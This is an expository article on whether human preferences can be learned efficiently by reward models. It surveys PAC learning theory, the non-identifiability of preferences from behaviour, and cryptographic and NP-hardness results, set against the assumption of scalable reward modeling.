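# Computational hardness of learning human preferences and values from data

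## Learnable in principle and learnable in practice

A learning problem is computationally hard when the data contain enough information to determine a rule, but no algorithm can find a good approximation to that rule in a feasible amount of time. Computer scientists have studied this kind of hardness since the 1980s, mainly for logical formulas and circuits. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers rarely write down what they want a system to value. Instead, they collect human judgements of its behaviour, train a network (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and use the predictions to train the system. This method works only if a training algorithm can learn to predict human judgements from examples.

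In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has handled fuzzy concepts well, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples. They expect a model with enough capacity and the right training algorithm to learn user intentions from data, so much depends on that algorithm. The paper lists five challenges: the amount of feedback, the mismatch between the situations people rate and those the system reaches, loopholes in the reward model, unacceptable outcomes, and the gap between the reward model and what the trained agent pursues. They do not claim that the list is complete, and it omits the computation needed to find the right reward function once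 the feedback determines it.

### Value learning as PAC learning

The usual framework for such questions, now called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant treated learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming and required it to finish in a polynomial number of steps.

Applied to values, it looks like this. An instance $x$ is a description of a situation, or of a pair of outcomes, in $n$ bits. The label $f(x)$ is a person's judgement: 1 if the situation is acceptable, or if the person prefers the first outcome, and 0 otherwise. The function $f$ is the intended concept. The learner does not know $f$, only that it belongs to some set of candidates, the concept class $C$. It receives instances that come independently from a distribution $D$, also unknown, together with their labels, and it outputs a hypothesis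 $h$. The error of $h$ is the probability that it disagrees with the person on a fresh instance:

$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) says that an algorithm learns $C$ if, for every $f$ in $C$, every distribution $D$, and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least $1-\delta$ a hypothesis $h$ with error at most $\varepsilon$. The accuracy parameter $\varepsilon$ allows for rare cases missing from the examples, and the confidence parameter $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative sample. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time are both at most polynomial in $n$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ (and in the size of $f$, where that varies), and if $h$ is quick to evaluate.

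The definition applies to a class of functions. Pitt and Valiant (1988) point out in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that any single concept is trivially learnable by an algorithm with that concept already written into it. So it makes no sense to ask whether one particular person's values are hard to learn, only whether the whole range of values a person might have, given what the designer knows, is hard to learn. Much of any disagreement about hardness is about how wide that range is.

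### Enough data, and then what?

Suppose the learner has some way of finding, in a finite set $H$ of hypotheses, one that agrees with every example it has seen. Then it needs only

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. The proof is short. A hypothesis with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and with $m$ independent examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives all $m$ examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Require that to be at most $\delta$, solve for $m$, and the bound follows. The size of $H$ enters only through its logarithm, which is roughly the length of the description that picks out one member.

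Suppose a person approves of a situation exactly when it meets every item on a private checklist, such as no deception, no injury and consent from everyone affected. With 100 yes-or-no features there are $3^{100}$ possible checklists, since the person may require, forbid or ignore each feature. For 1% error at 99% confidence, the bound is about 11,400 examples. Finding a checklist that fits the examples is also easy. The learner starts with a list of every possible requirement, including contradictory ones, and deletes each requirement that some approved situation violates. The remaining list agrees with the data.

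Human judgement is presumably richer than a checklist, so suppose instead that the class is all circuits of 1,000 two-input gates on 100 input bits. Each gate computes one of 16 functions of two bits and takes each input from one of at most 1,100 places (the 100 input bits and the 1,000 gates), so there are at most $(16 \times 1{,}100^2)^{1{,}000}$ circuits. The natural logarithm of this number is about 16,780, so about 1.7 million examples suffice for 1% error at 99% confidence. These would fit in about 21 megabytes. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million would take fewer than 1,000 more examples.

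The obvious way to use those 21 megabytes is to try circuits one by one until one fits, but there are about $2^{24{,}200}$ circuits. A machine that had tested a billion billion circuits every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $2^{120}$ of them.

A class can be too large to enumerate and still be easy to search. There are far too many checklists to enumerate, for example, but the deletion procedure finds a good one in a single pass through the data. The difficulty depends on whether the class has structure that a better algorithm can exploit. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn all circuits of polynomial size, but a hypothesis that agrees with those examples may be very hard to find.

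The bound above is no use for an infinite class, such as rules that weigh real-valued features. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, building on earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaced $\ln|H|$ with a measure of how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of instances if its members can label that set in every possible way, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie on one line, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For linear threshold rules on $n$ real numbers it is $n+1$. Linear programming finds a consistent rule of this kind in polynomial time, so learning this class takes modest amounts of both data and computation. The VC dimension measures only the data needed, and two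 classes with the same dimension can differ enormously in how much computation it takes to search them.

### Three ways for the assumption to fail

Leike and colleagues' assumption could be false because the data does not determine people's preferences, because there is too little data, or because finding those preferences takes too much computation. These problems are easy to confuse because each results in a reward model that gets people's preferences wrong.

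A learner with unlimited computing power could complete any search, but it could still have too little data or a target that the data don't determine. Unlimited data of the same kind would fix only the shortage at first, leaving an undetermined target undetermined. It would eventually remove the need for a search too, because a learner that had seen every case could store the answers in a lookup table, an extreme that Leike and colleagues mention. For situations of 100 bits, the table would have about $10^{30}$ rows. If a class is computationally hard to learn, no polynomial number of extra examples makes it easy.

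*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that behaviour alone does not determine a person's preferences, even when the behaviour is fully known. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores the actions available in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, the rule by which the person acts. Even an observer who knows $\pi$ and the environment perfectly, and so has nothing to gain from more observation, cannot recover $R$. Every reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because a planner could ignore its input and always output $\pi$. Someone who eats cake every evening may love cake and plan well, hate cake and systematically choose what they hate,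 or want nothing and eat by reflex.

A preference for simple hypotheses usually solves this sort of problem. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain that the preference helps in PAC learning by keeping the set of candidates small, so that the examples can rule out the wrong ones. Any equally small set that contains the target would also work, and simplicity is mostly a convenient way to get one when little is known about the target. In Mindermann and Armstrong's setting, the examples cannot rule out any of the compatible pairs of planner and reward, because every such pair predicts the behaviour perfectly, so the choice among them has to rest on simplicity alone.

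It chooses badly. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Any compatible pair yields $\pi$ as soon as one applies $p$ to $R$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Three degenerate pairs come within a few lines of code of that floor, at least in any programming language that expresses basic operations briefly:

- a planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero everywhere;
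- a planner that greedily maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that greedily minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that second reward function.

An accurate account of the person would also have to record how strong each bias is and where it operates, so Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with an informal argument, that it is more complex than these three. They also show, without relying on this conjecture, that reversing the sign of the true reward and adjusting the planner to reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. A preference for simplicity is therefore not enough to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The observer lacks an assumption about how wants and behaviour are connected. People often agree about what others want, so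 they must share some assumptions of this kind.

The PAC set-up avoids the problem by using the person's judgements as labels. A network that predicts judgements has a definite target, whatever the person's planner is. Whether the judgements express what the person values is a separate question, which more computing power does not settle. The computation needed for the search is an obstacle even when the goal is only to predict the judgements.

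Shortage of data is the more familiar worry. Leike and colleagues ask whether people can label enough examples within a realistic budget. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, poses two open problems in sequence. The first is under what conditions the available data identify the reward function that encodes what people care about. The second is how many samples it takes to learn that function to a given accuracy when the data do identify it. The agenda does not follow these with a problem about the learner's running time, although it asks for polynomial-time methods in a separate question about agents' prior beliefs.

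Leike and colleagues do use complexity theory, but to support a different assumption, that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. They appeal to the common belief that P differs from NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The same belief leaves room for learning to be hard. Pitt and Valiant observe that if P equalled NP, most reasonable concept classes would be efficiently learnable, because a learner could draw enough examples and then search for a hypothesis that agrees with them, and that agreement is quick to check. Anyone who relies on the gap between checking and finding therefore has to allow that the right reward function may be slow to find.

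### Which hardness results would matter

Theorists have proved many classes hard to learn under various assumptions, but most of these theorems imply less about human values than they seem to. The class of 3-term DNF formulas is a good example. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of ANDs, so a person whose judgements have this form has three checklists and approves of any situation that fully satisfies at least one. With 100 features there are at most $27^{100}$ such formulas, so about 33,400 examples are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence. But Pitt and Valiant proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class if its output must also be three checklists, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe.

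Their proof turns colouring puzzles into data sets. The puzzle is to decide whether the points of a network can be painted with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The data set contains an approved situation for each point $i$, in which only feature $i$ is absent, and a disapproved situation for each line between $i$ and $j$, in which only features $i$ and $j$ are absent. If a colouring exists, three checklists fit these data. The red list demands every feature whose point is not red, and the blue and green lists follow the same rule. The situation for point $i$ passes the list of its own colour. The situation for a line could pass the red list only if both its ends were red, which the colouring forbids, and the same holds for the other two lists. Conversely,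 any three checklists that fit the data give a legal colouring. If the permitted error is so low that the learner must get every example right, the learner has to solve the puzzle.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may give its answer in a different form. "List A or list B or list C" is logically the same as a long AND of short clauses, each of which takes one item from each list and requires at least one of the three to hold. With 100 features, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses of up to three items. If the learner treats each clause as a new feature, the deletion procedure for a single checklist finds a formula that fits. However, the larger set of candidates raises the bound on the data needed from about 33,400 examples to about 91 million.

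A proper learner must output a hypothesis in the form of the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output any efficient predictor. A reward model is an improper learner, because nobody requires its weights to have the same form as the person's reasons. Kearns and Valiant (1994) note in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that a proof that learning is infeasible with one form of answer does not rule out that it is easy with another, as turned out to be true for DNF formulas with a few terms. So only hardness of improper learning would count against Leike and colleagues.

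The examples so far are in the realizable case, where some member of the class matches the labels perfectly. People don't fit this case, because they contradict themselves and no simple class is likely to contain their judgements exactly. Agnostic learning allows any labels. If the best member of the class has error OPT, the learner has to reach error at most $\text{OPT} + \varepsilon$. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that agnostic learning is hard even for a single checklist, the easiest example above, if a natural assumption about random K-SAT holds. The assumption is roughly that no efficient algorithm can certify that a large random collection of constraints on true-or-false variables has no solution.

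The difficulty of learning depends greatly on the pattern of errors. If a person's labels flip at random, at any fixed rate below one half, checklists stay efficiently learnable. The agnostic model lets mistakes fall wherever they do the most harm. Human mistakes probably lie somewhere in between. Mindermann and Armstrong stress that biases such as anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate) are highly systematic, so one cannot assume that errors are random. But these biases are not chosen to make learning hard, so a theorem about the worst possible pattern of mistakes does not automatically apply to them.

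Hardness also depends on how the situations are distributed. The PAC definition requires success on every distribution, so one hard distribution is enough to make a class hard to learn. In the colouring proof, every situation lacks exactly one or two features, and the situations are chosen to encode a puzzle. Pitt and Valiant say that their proofs show infeasibility only for particular distributions. Learning can be much faster when the distribution is fixed. For DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, the fastest known algorithm that works on every distribution takes time of about $2^{n^{1/3}}$, whereas $n^{O(\log(n/\varepsilon))}$ is enough on uniformly random inputs, according to Servedio. The uniform case is easier because a random situation satisfies a checklist of $t$ items with probability $2^{-t}$, so the learner can ignore long checklists with almost no loss of accuracy.

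The situations that people judge are neither uniformly random nor built to encode puzzles, so it is hard to say which of the two results describes them better. A guarantee for one distribution also no longer applies when the trained system encounters situations unlike those that people rated. The long checklist that the learner could safely ignore in training may matter in those new situations.

To challenge the assumption, a hardness result should apply to every efficiently computable hypothesis a learner could output, and it should hold on a distribution that wasn't chosen to make learning hard. Pseudorandom functions provide such a result if standard cryptography is secure, because no efficient algorithm can learn them, even from uniformly random inputs with perfectly accurate labels.

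## Concepts that no efficient algorithm can learn if cryptography is secure

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Formally, a function $g$ is one-way if it can be computed efficiently, but any efficient algorithm given $g(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output. Negligible means that the chance eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$, where $n$ is the length of $x$. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning*, Kanade (2017) considers cryptography hardly conceivable without them.

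A pseudorandom function is really a family of functions $f_k$, one for each secret key $k$. Anyone who has the key can compute $f_k$ quickly. Someone who lacks it can ask for the value of $f_k$ at any inputs they like and still not be able to tell it from a truly random function, whose value at each input comes from a separate coin toss. Formally, for every efficient tester $T$ that answers 0 or 1, the difference

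$$\left|\Pr_{k}\left[T^{f_k}=1\right]-\Pr_{g}\left[T^{g}=1\right]\right|$$

is negligible. Here $k$ is a random key, $g$ is a truly random function, and the superscript marks the function whose values $T$ may request.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build pseudorandom functions from one-way functions. As Bogdanov and Rosen recount in *Pseudorandom Functions*, the construction starts from a length-doubling pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string to twice its length so that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a truly random string. (Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later proved that every one-way function yields such a generator.) To compute $f_k$ on an input, one starts with $k$ and reads the input bit by bit. At each bit, one applies the generator to the current string and keeps the left half of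 the output if the bit is 0 or the right half if it is 1. The first bit of the final string can serve as a yes-or-no label. There are $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit inputs, but computing the label for any one of them takes only 128 applications of the generator.

### Why a learner would break a pseudorandom function

Valiant pointed out the consequence for learning in the paper that introduced the PAC model. Suppose some efficient algorithm $A$ learns the class of all $f_k$ from $m$ uniformly random examples, with error at most $\varepsilon$ and failure probability at most $\delta$. A sealed box contains either $f_k$, for a random key, or a truly random function, and a tester can find out which as follows.

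1. Choose $m$ random inputs, ask the box for their labels, and give the labelled examples to $A$, which returns a hypothesis $h$.
2. Choose one more random input $x$ and ask the box for its label.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if $h(x)$ matches that label, and "random" if it does not.

If the box contains $f_k$, then $h$ predicts the new label with probability at least $(1-\delta)(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 98% when both parameters are 1%. If the box contains a truly random function, the label of $x$ is a coin toss independent of the examples, unless $x$ was one of them, which has probability at most $m/2^n$. So $h$ is right with probability at most $1/2 + m/2^{n+1}$. The tester therefore answers "pseudorandom" about 98% of the time in the first case and about 50% of the time in the second. Each step is efficient, so this contradicts the assumption that $f_k$ is pseudorandom.

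The argument requires only that $h$ be quick to compute, so it covers improper learners. It also covers learners that do only slightly better than guessing. If $h$ were right with probability $1/2+\gamma$, the tester's advantage would be about $\gamma$, so even an edge of $1/n^{100}$ would break the function. Since the tester may choose its inputs, a learner that chooses which inputs to have labeled also fails. Because the key is random, the learner fails for typical keys, not just a few.

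An algorithm that learns a class of functions must be able to learn every function in it, so any class that contains pseudorandom functions is at least as hard to learn as those functions. In particular, if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all polynomial-size circuits.

### A 128-bit key

Let the key and the input both have 128 bits. There are at most $2^{128}$ functions in the class, so the bound on sample size from the previous section gives

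$$m \geq \frac{1}{0.01}\left(128\ln 2 + \ln 100\right) \approx 9{,}300$$

examples for 1% error at 99% confidence. They would fit in about 150 kilobytes. Even this is generous. Functions with different keys should agree on about half of all inputs, so a wrong key should match $m$ random examples with probability of about $2^{-m}$. After 135 examples, which take up about two kilobytes, the chance that any wrong key still fits is below 1%.

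The data then determine the function completely, and the remaining task is to find the key. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 780 times the age of the universe to try them all. An efficient learner cannot distinguish this function from a truly random function on 128 bits, which is impossible to learn only because there is too little data, since only the full table of $2^{128}$ labels determines it.

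The theorem about pseudorandom functions describes what happens as keys grow longer. It does not strictly apply to functions with keys of a fixed length, because trying every key then takes a constant, though enormous, amount of time. For functions of fixed size, cryptographers make a concrete claim. A function has 128 bits of security if an attack that runs for $t$ steps gains an advantage of at most about $t/2^{128}$. The tester described above runs for little longer than the learner inside it, so the same limit applies to learning. A learner that ran for $10^{27}$ steps on such a function could expect to beat guessing by at most about three parts in a trillion.

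This is a conjecture about particular functions, and the evidence for it is that many people have tried and failed to break them. The best-known candidate is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) with a 128-bit key, a cipher in public use since 2001. The best published key-recovery attacks on the full cipher are only slightly faster than trying every key.

A person's judgements as a whole cannot be pseudorandom, because a tester could distinguish them from random answers by asking about a situation and then about the same situation with one trivial detail changed. A pseudorandom function would give matching answers about half the time, whereas a person nearly always would. But part of a concept could still be hard to learn. Suppose that 95% of a person's judgements follow an easily learned rule and the other 5% depend on a pseudorandom function. A learner could master the rule but would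 have to guess on the rest, so its error would stay at about 2.5% even with any feasible number of further examples. Cryptographic hardness therefore threatens the last few per cent of accuracy at least as much as it threatens learning as a whole.

### RSA as a learning problem

Polynomial-size circuits are about the richest class that anyone could hope to learn, so their hardness is not too surprising. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* extends the result to much simpler classes under a stronger assumption. Kearns and Valiant compare the learner to an eavesdropper. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages of her choice as she likes, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of decryption. If she could learn to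 decrypt from these examples, the cryptosystem would be insecure.

Their main example is RSA, the cryptosystem of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The owner of a key picks two large primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes their product $N$ along with an exponent $e$. To encrypt a number $x$, a sender computes $y = x^e \bmod N$, the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$. The owner, who knows $p$ and $q$, can compute a private exponent $d$ such that $y^d \bmod N = x$.

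As a small example, let $N = 33$ and $e = 3$. The message $x = 5$ is encrypted as $y = 26$, since $5^3 = 125 = 3 \times 33 + 26$. Kearns and Valiant label each ciphertext with the last bit of its message, so 26 gets the label 1 because 5 is odd. The concept to be learned is "the message behind this ciphertext is odd", which depends on the secret factors of $N$.

Suppose an efficient algorithm learned this concept slightly better than chance. The eavesdropper could make the examples herself, run the algorithm, and obtain a program that guesses the last bit of an unknown message with a small advantage. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr had proved that such an advantage is enough to recover the whole message, so the algorithm would break RSA.

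A simpler argument gives a weaker result than their theorem. Kanade considers the case $e = 3$, where decryption means taking a cube root modulo $N$. If $p$ and $q$ have $n$ bits each, the cube root has $2n$ bits. A learner that predicted every bit with error at most $\varepsilon/2n$ would recover the whole root with error at most $\varepsilon$, so at least one of the bits is hard to learn accurately. The argument does not identify which one, and it does not rule out a learner that predicts each bit correctly 90% of the time.

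What remains is to show that the concept is simple. In the toy case the private exponent is $d = 7$, and since $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, the owner decrypts 26 by multiplying three of its powers:

$$26^1 \cdot 26^2 \cdot 26^4 \equiv 26 \cdot 16 \cdot 25 \equiv 5 \pmod{33}.$$

Anyone can compute these powers by repeated squaring without knowing the secret, so Kearns and Valiant can include them in the example without revealing anything new. Evaluating the concept then only requires selecting the right powers, multiplying them and taking the last bit of the result. A circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can do that, and one can rewrite such a circuit as a logical formula of polynomial size. Including the powers makes each example long, about 4.2 million bits (half a megabyte) with primes of 1,024 bits.

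Kearns and Valiant obtain the same result from two related assumptions. One is that factoring is hard when both primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4. The other is that, without the factors of $N$, it is hard to recognise which numbers are squares modulo $N$. Any of the three assumptions makes the following classes hard to learn:

- Boolean formulas of polynomial size;
- finite automata of polynomial size, which are machines that read the input one bit at a time and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in;
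- threshold circuits of some constant depth and polynomial size, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1, and which Kearns and Valiant regard as a simplified form of neural network.

As with pseudorandom functions, the code-breaker only runs the hypothesis and doesn't use its internal structure, so a neural network would be as useful for breaking RSA as a formula. The hypothesis also needs to be only slightly more accurate than guessing, so Kearns and Valiant rule out weak learners too, which they define as algorithms with error below $1/2 - 1/p(n)$ for some polynomial $p$. Schapire later proved that an algorithm that does slightly better than chance on every distribution can be turned into an accurate one by training it repeatedly on the cases it gets wrong. Ruling out weak learners therefore adds little to a proof that no learner succeeds on all distributions, but it does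 show that on the particular distribution in the proof, the learner can't get even a rough approximation to improve on.

That distribution is unusual because every example contains a ciphertext, its powers and the public key, and strings of this form are a vanishingly small fraction of all strings of the same length. The distribution also changes with the target, because the public key is the product of the target's secret primes. A stronger version of the theorem, which covers formulas that use no negations and mention each variable at most once, depends even more on the distribution. Its proof simplifies the formula by replacing each repeated mention of a variable with a new variable, and uses a more contrived distribution that always gives the copies the same value.

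So the theorem leaves open whether formulas are hard to learn on situations that arise naturally. Naor and Reingold gave a partial answer by building functions that constant-depth threshold circuits can compute and that are pseudorandom if factoring or a related number-theoretic problem is hard. By the sealed-box argument, these circuits are then hard to learn even on uniformly random inputs.

### Parities, lattices and weighted scores

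Some concepts are much simpler than decryption and become hard to learn only when the labels contain errors. A parity picks out a subset of the features and gives the label 1 if an odd number of them are present. With perfect labels, parities are easy to learn, because each example is a linear equation about which features belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations. (Training by gradient descent is another matter.)

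Now suppose that there are 1,000 features and each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of everything else. The true parity matches about 90% of the labels and any other parity about 50%, so about 8,700 uniformly random examples suffice to identify the true one with 99% confidence. But Gaussian elimination no longer works reliably, because one wrong equation corrupts the entire solution, and 1,000 randomly chosen examples are all correct only about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. The best known algorithm, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time of about $2^{n/\log n}$ for $n$ features, which is only a little better than exponential.

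The learning parity with noise assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn parities from noisy examples. This assumption is directly about the hardness of learning, and cryptographers build ciphers on it. Improper learning, which lets the learner output any program that predicts well instead of a parity, does not avoid the hardness, because on uniformly random inputs a method due to Goldreich and Levin converts any program that predicts a parity noticeably better than chance into a short list of candidate parities that includes the right one.

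Random errors did no serious damage to learning checklists in the previous section, but they turn learning parities from an easy problem into one that nobody can solve efficiently. Whether random mistakes in human feedback are a computational problem therefore depends on the concept behind the feedback. Checklists can still be learned despite such mistakes because each required feature can be detected separately in the data. In a parity over several features, each feature looks unrelated to the label until the learner has the rest of the subset.

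Learning with errors is the same problem with larger numbers. The secret is a list of integers $s_1, \dots, s_n$ modulo some number $q$. Each example contains uniformly random integers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ together with the value

$$b = a_1s_1 + \dots + a_ns_n + \text{a small random error} \pmod q.$$

The evidence for this assumption is better than the evidence for the one about parities. Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for typical instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for even the hardest instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two points of the grid. A large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would remove the basis of Kearns and Valiant's theorem, but no one knows how to use one to solve these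 lattice problems efficiently.

Klivans and Sherstov used Regev's cryptosystems to show that a class closer to familiar models of human judgement is hard to learn. A single halfspace, or linear threshold rule, is easy to learn from consistent labels. An intersection of halfspaces requires several weighted totals to all reach their thresholds, as when a person wants an outcome to be kind enough, fair enough and safe enough at once. Klivans and Sherstov proved that no efficient algorithm, proper or improper, learns intersections of $n^{c}$ halfspaces over $n$ features, for any constant $c > 0$, unless a version of the shortest-vector problem has an efficient solution in the worst case. They got the same result for neural networks with one hidden layer. As in the RSA proof, the hard distribution consists of ciphertexts. The number of halfspaces must also grow with the number of features, so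 the theorem does not apply to a person who weighs two or three considerations.

| What is hard to learn | Assumption | Inputs | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of polynomial size | One-way functions exist | Uniformly random | Exact |
| Formulas, finite automata, constant-depth threshold circuits | RSA, a form of factoring, or recognising squares is hard | Encodings of specially constructed numbers, such as ciphertexts | Exact |
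| Parities | Learning parity with noise is itself hard | Uniformly random | Flipped at random |
| Linear functions modulo $q$ | Learning with errors is itself hard (follows from the quantum hardness of worst-case lattice problems) | Uniformly random | Small random errors |
| Intersections of $n^c$ halfspaces | A worst-case lattice problem is hard | Ciphertexts | Exact |

In general, stronger assumptions give hardness for smaller classes, but less familiar assumptions carry more risk of being false. Kanade gives the example of hardness results for several small classes that Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz published in 2014, based on new assumptions about random constraints. A year later, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer showed that one of those assumptions was false. The approach still has a solid basis, because learning is closely tied to detecting random labels. *On Learning vs. Refutation*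 shows that an efficient PAC learner for a class yields an efficient way to certify that certain systems of equations with random right-hand sides have no good solution, and that the converse also holds. For any particular small class, it is still an open question whether that certification is hard.

### Replacing cryptography with P ≠ NP

As far as anyone knows, all of these assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. A better result would show that improper learning is hard if P ≠ NP, as Pitt and Valiant showed for proper learning. Such a proof would follow their colouring proof by turning each puzzle into a data set that some small circuit fits if the puzzle has a solution, and that no efficient learner can fit otherwise.

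In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, explained why this has not worked. If a reduction of this direct kind existed for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite series of ever larger problem classes built on top of NP, and most theorists believe that all its levels are different. They also considered more flexible reductions, which may examine the learner's hypotheses and send it new data sets over a constant number of rounds. Such a reduction would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography.

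The second result follows from how a reduction generates its data set. The reduction must contain a program that turns random bits $r$ into an instance $x$ and a label $y$. If one-way functions do not exist, then given a new $x$, one can efficiently find random bits that make the program output $x$, and run the program on those bits to read off the label. This predicts the labels without learning the rule behind them. The reduction needs only accurate predictions, so it still solves the original problem, at least on typical instances. Such a reduction would therefore show that NP is easy on average if one-way functions do not exist, which theorists have been trying to prove for decades. The same limits apply to agnostic learning. Applebaum and colleagues did not rule out reductions with an unlimited number of rounds, and their results are not evidence that learning is easy.

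Several recent papers come closer to proving NP-hardness by changing the task. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that learning short programs is NP-hard. The input is a description of a distribution of labelled examples, and the task is to tell two cases apart. In one, some efficient program of length $s$ gets every label right. In the other, no program of length up to $s \cdot n^{\varepsilon}$ does noticeably better than guessing, even with unlimited running time. Here $\varepsilon$ shrinks very slowly as $n$ grows. This was a considerable advance because Ko had shown in the early 1990s that most standard proof techniques could not establish such a result. Some cognitive scientists have since used Hirahara's result to argue that human-like AI is intractable.

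But the theorem does not cover improper learning. In Hirahara's construction, the program that fits the data computes a parity and the labels contain no errors, so Gaussian elimination finds a rule that predicts every label. The hard part is deciding whether that rule can be compressed into a much shorter program. A reward model has no comparable limit on its length, so the theorem gives no reason to think it would fail. The gap looks small in one respect, since Hirahara observes that increasing the factor from $n^{\varepsilon}$ to $1.01n$ would already prove that NP is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case, which is another famous open problem.

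*Witness Encryption and NP-hardness of Learning* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2025) shows that witness encryption for NP would make improper learning NP-hard in the agnostic setting. Witness encryption lets a person encrypt a message so that anyone who can solve a given puzzle can read it, and no one can if the puzzle has no solution. The reduction turns a puzzle into a learning problem by encrypting a random bit under the puzzle, then using the ciphertext as the instance and the bit as its label. If the puzzle has a solution, a small circuit with the solution built in predicts every label, and otherwise no efficient circuit beats guessing. The paper also proves the converse, that a sufficiently well-behaved reduction from an NP problem to this learning task would provide witness encryption for that problem.

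Witness encryption follows from indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no one can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Many cryptographers now expect that such obfuscation exists. Goldberg and Kabanets therefore read their result as evidence that improper learning is NP-hard, though no unconditional proof is known.

In their reduction, the learner only sees ciphertexts. In June 2026, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets removed this restriction in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, so that every possible input has some chance of appearing. A distribution that covers every input can still put almost all its weight on unusual ones. They had to assume a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation and that no proof system for propositional logic is close to optimal, meaning that for every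 such system there is another that proves some statements with much shorter proofs. Their proof shows that a reduction exists, but nobody knows how to write it down. They regard an unconditional proof as out of reach at present.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the obstacle in a different way. It studies how hard learning is with only a little data, rather than trying to show that learning is hard with any amount. In the paper's concept class, each useful instance specifies a logical puzzle and a position, and its label is the bit at that position in an encoded solution to the puzzle. Because the code is redundant, a large enough share of the encoded bits determines the rest. All the useful instances that a given learner sees contain the same puzzle.

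A learner with unlimited time needs only one useful example, because it can read the puzzle, solve it, and work out all the other labels. The class has VC dimension 1. A learner with about $n$ examples can avoid solving the puzzle, because the labels reveal most of the encoded solution and it can decode the rest. A fast learner with very few examples would have to solve the puzzle quickly. The randomised exponential time hypothesis, a strong but standard form of P ≠ NP, implies that for some constant $c$, any learner with at most $cn$ examples needs exponential time. A modified construction gives the same tradeoff on uniformly random inputs.

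For reward models, this difficulty goes away with more data, unlike the difficulty of learning a pseudorandom function. But a developer who used the VC dimension, or another measure of the concept's information content, to decide how many human judgements to collect could end up with far too few for any feasible algorithm to learn from.

### When hard learning yields cryptography

The sealed-box argument shows that cryptography makes learning hard. Goldberg and Kabanets report that Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proved in 1993 that the converse also holds for average-case learning, so private-key cryptography is breakable if and only if PAC learning is easy in that setting.

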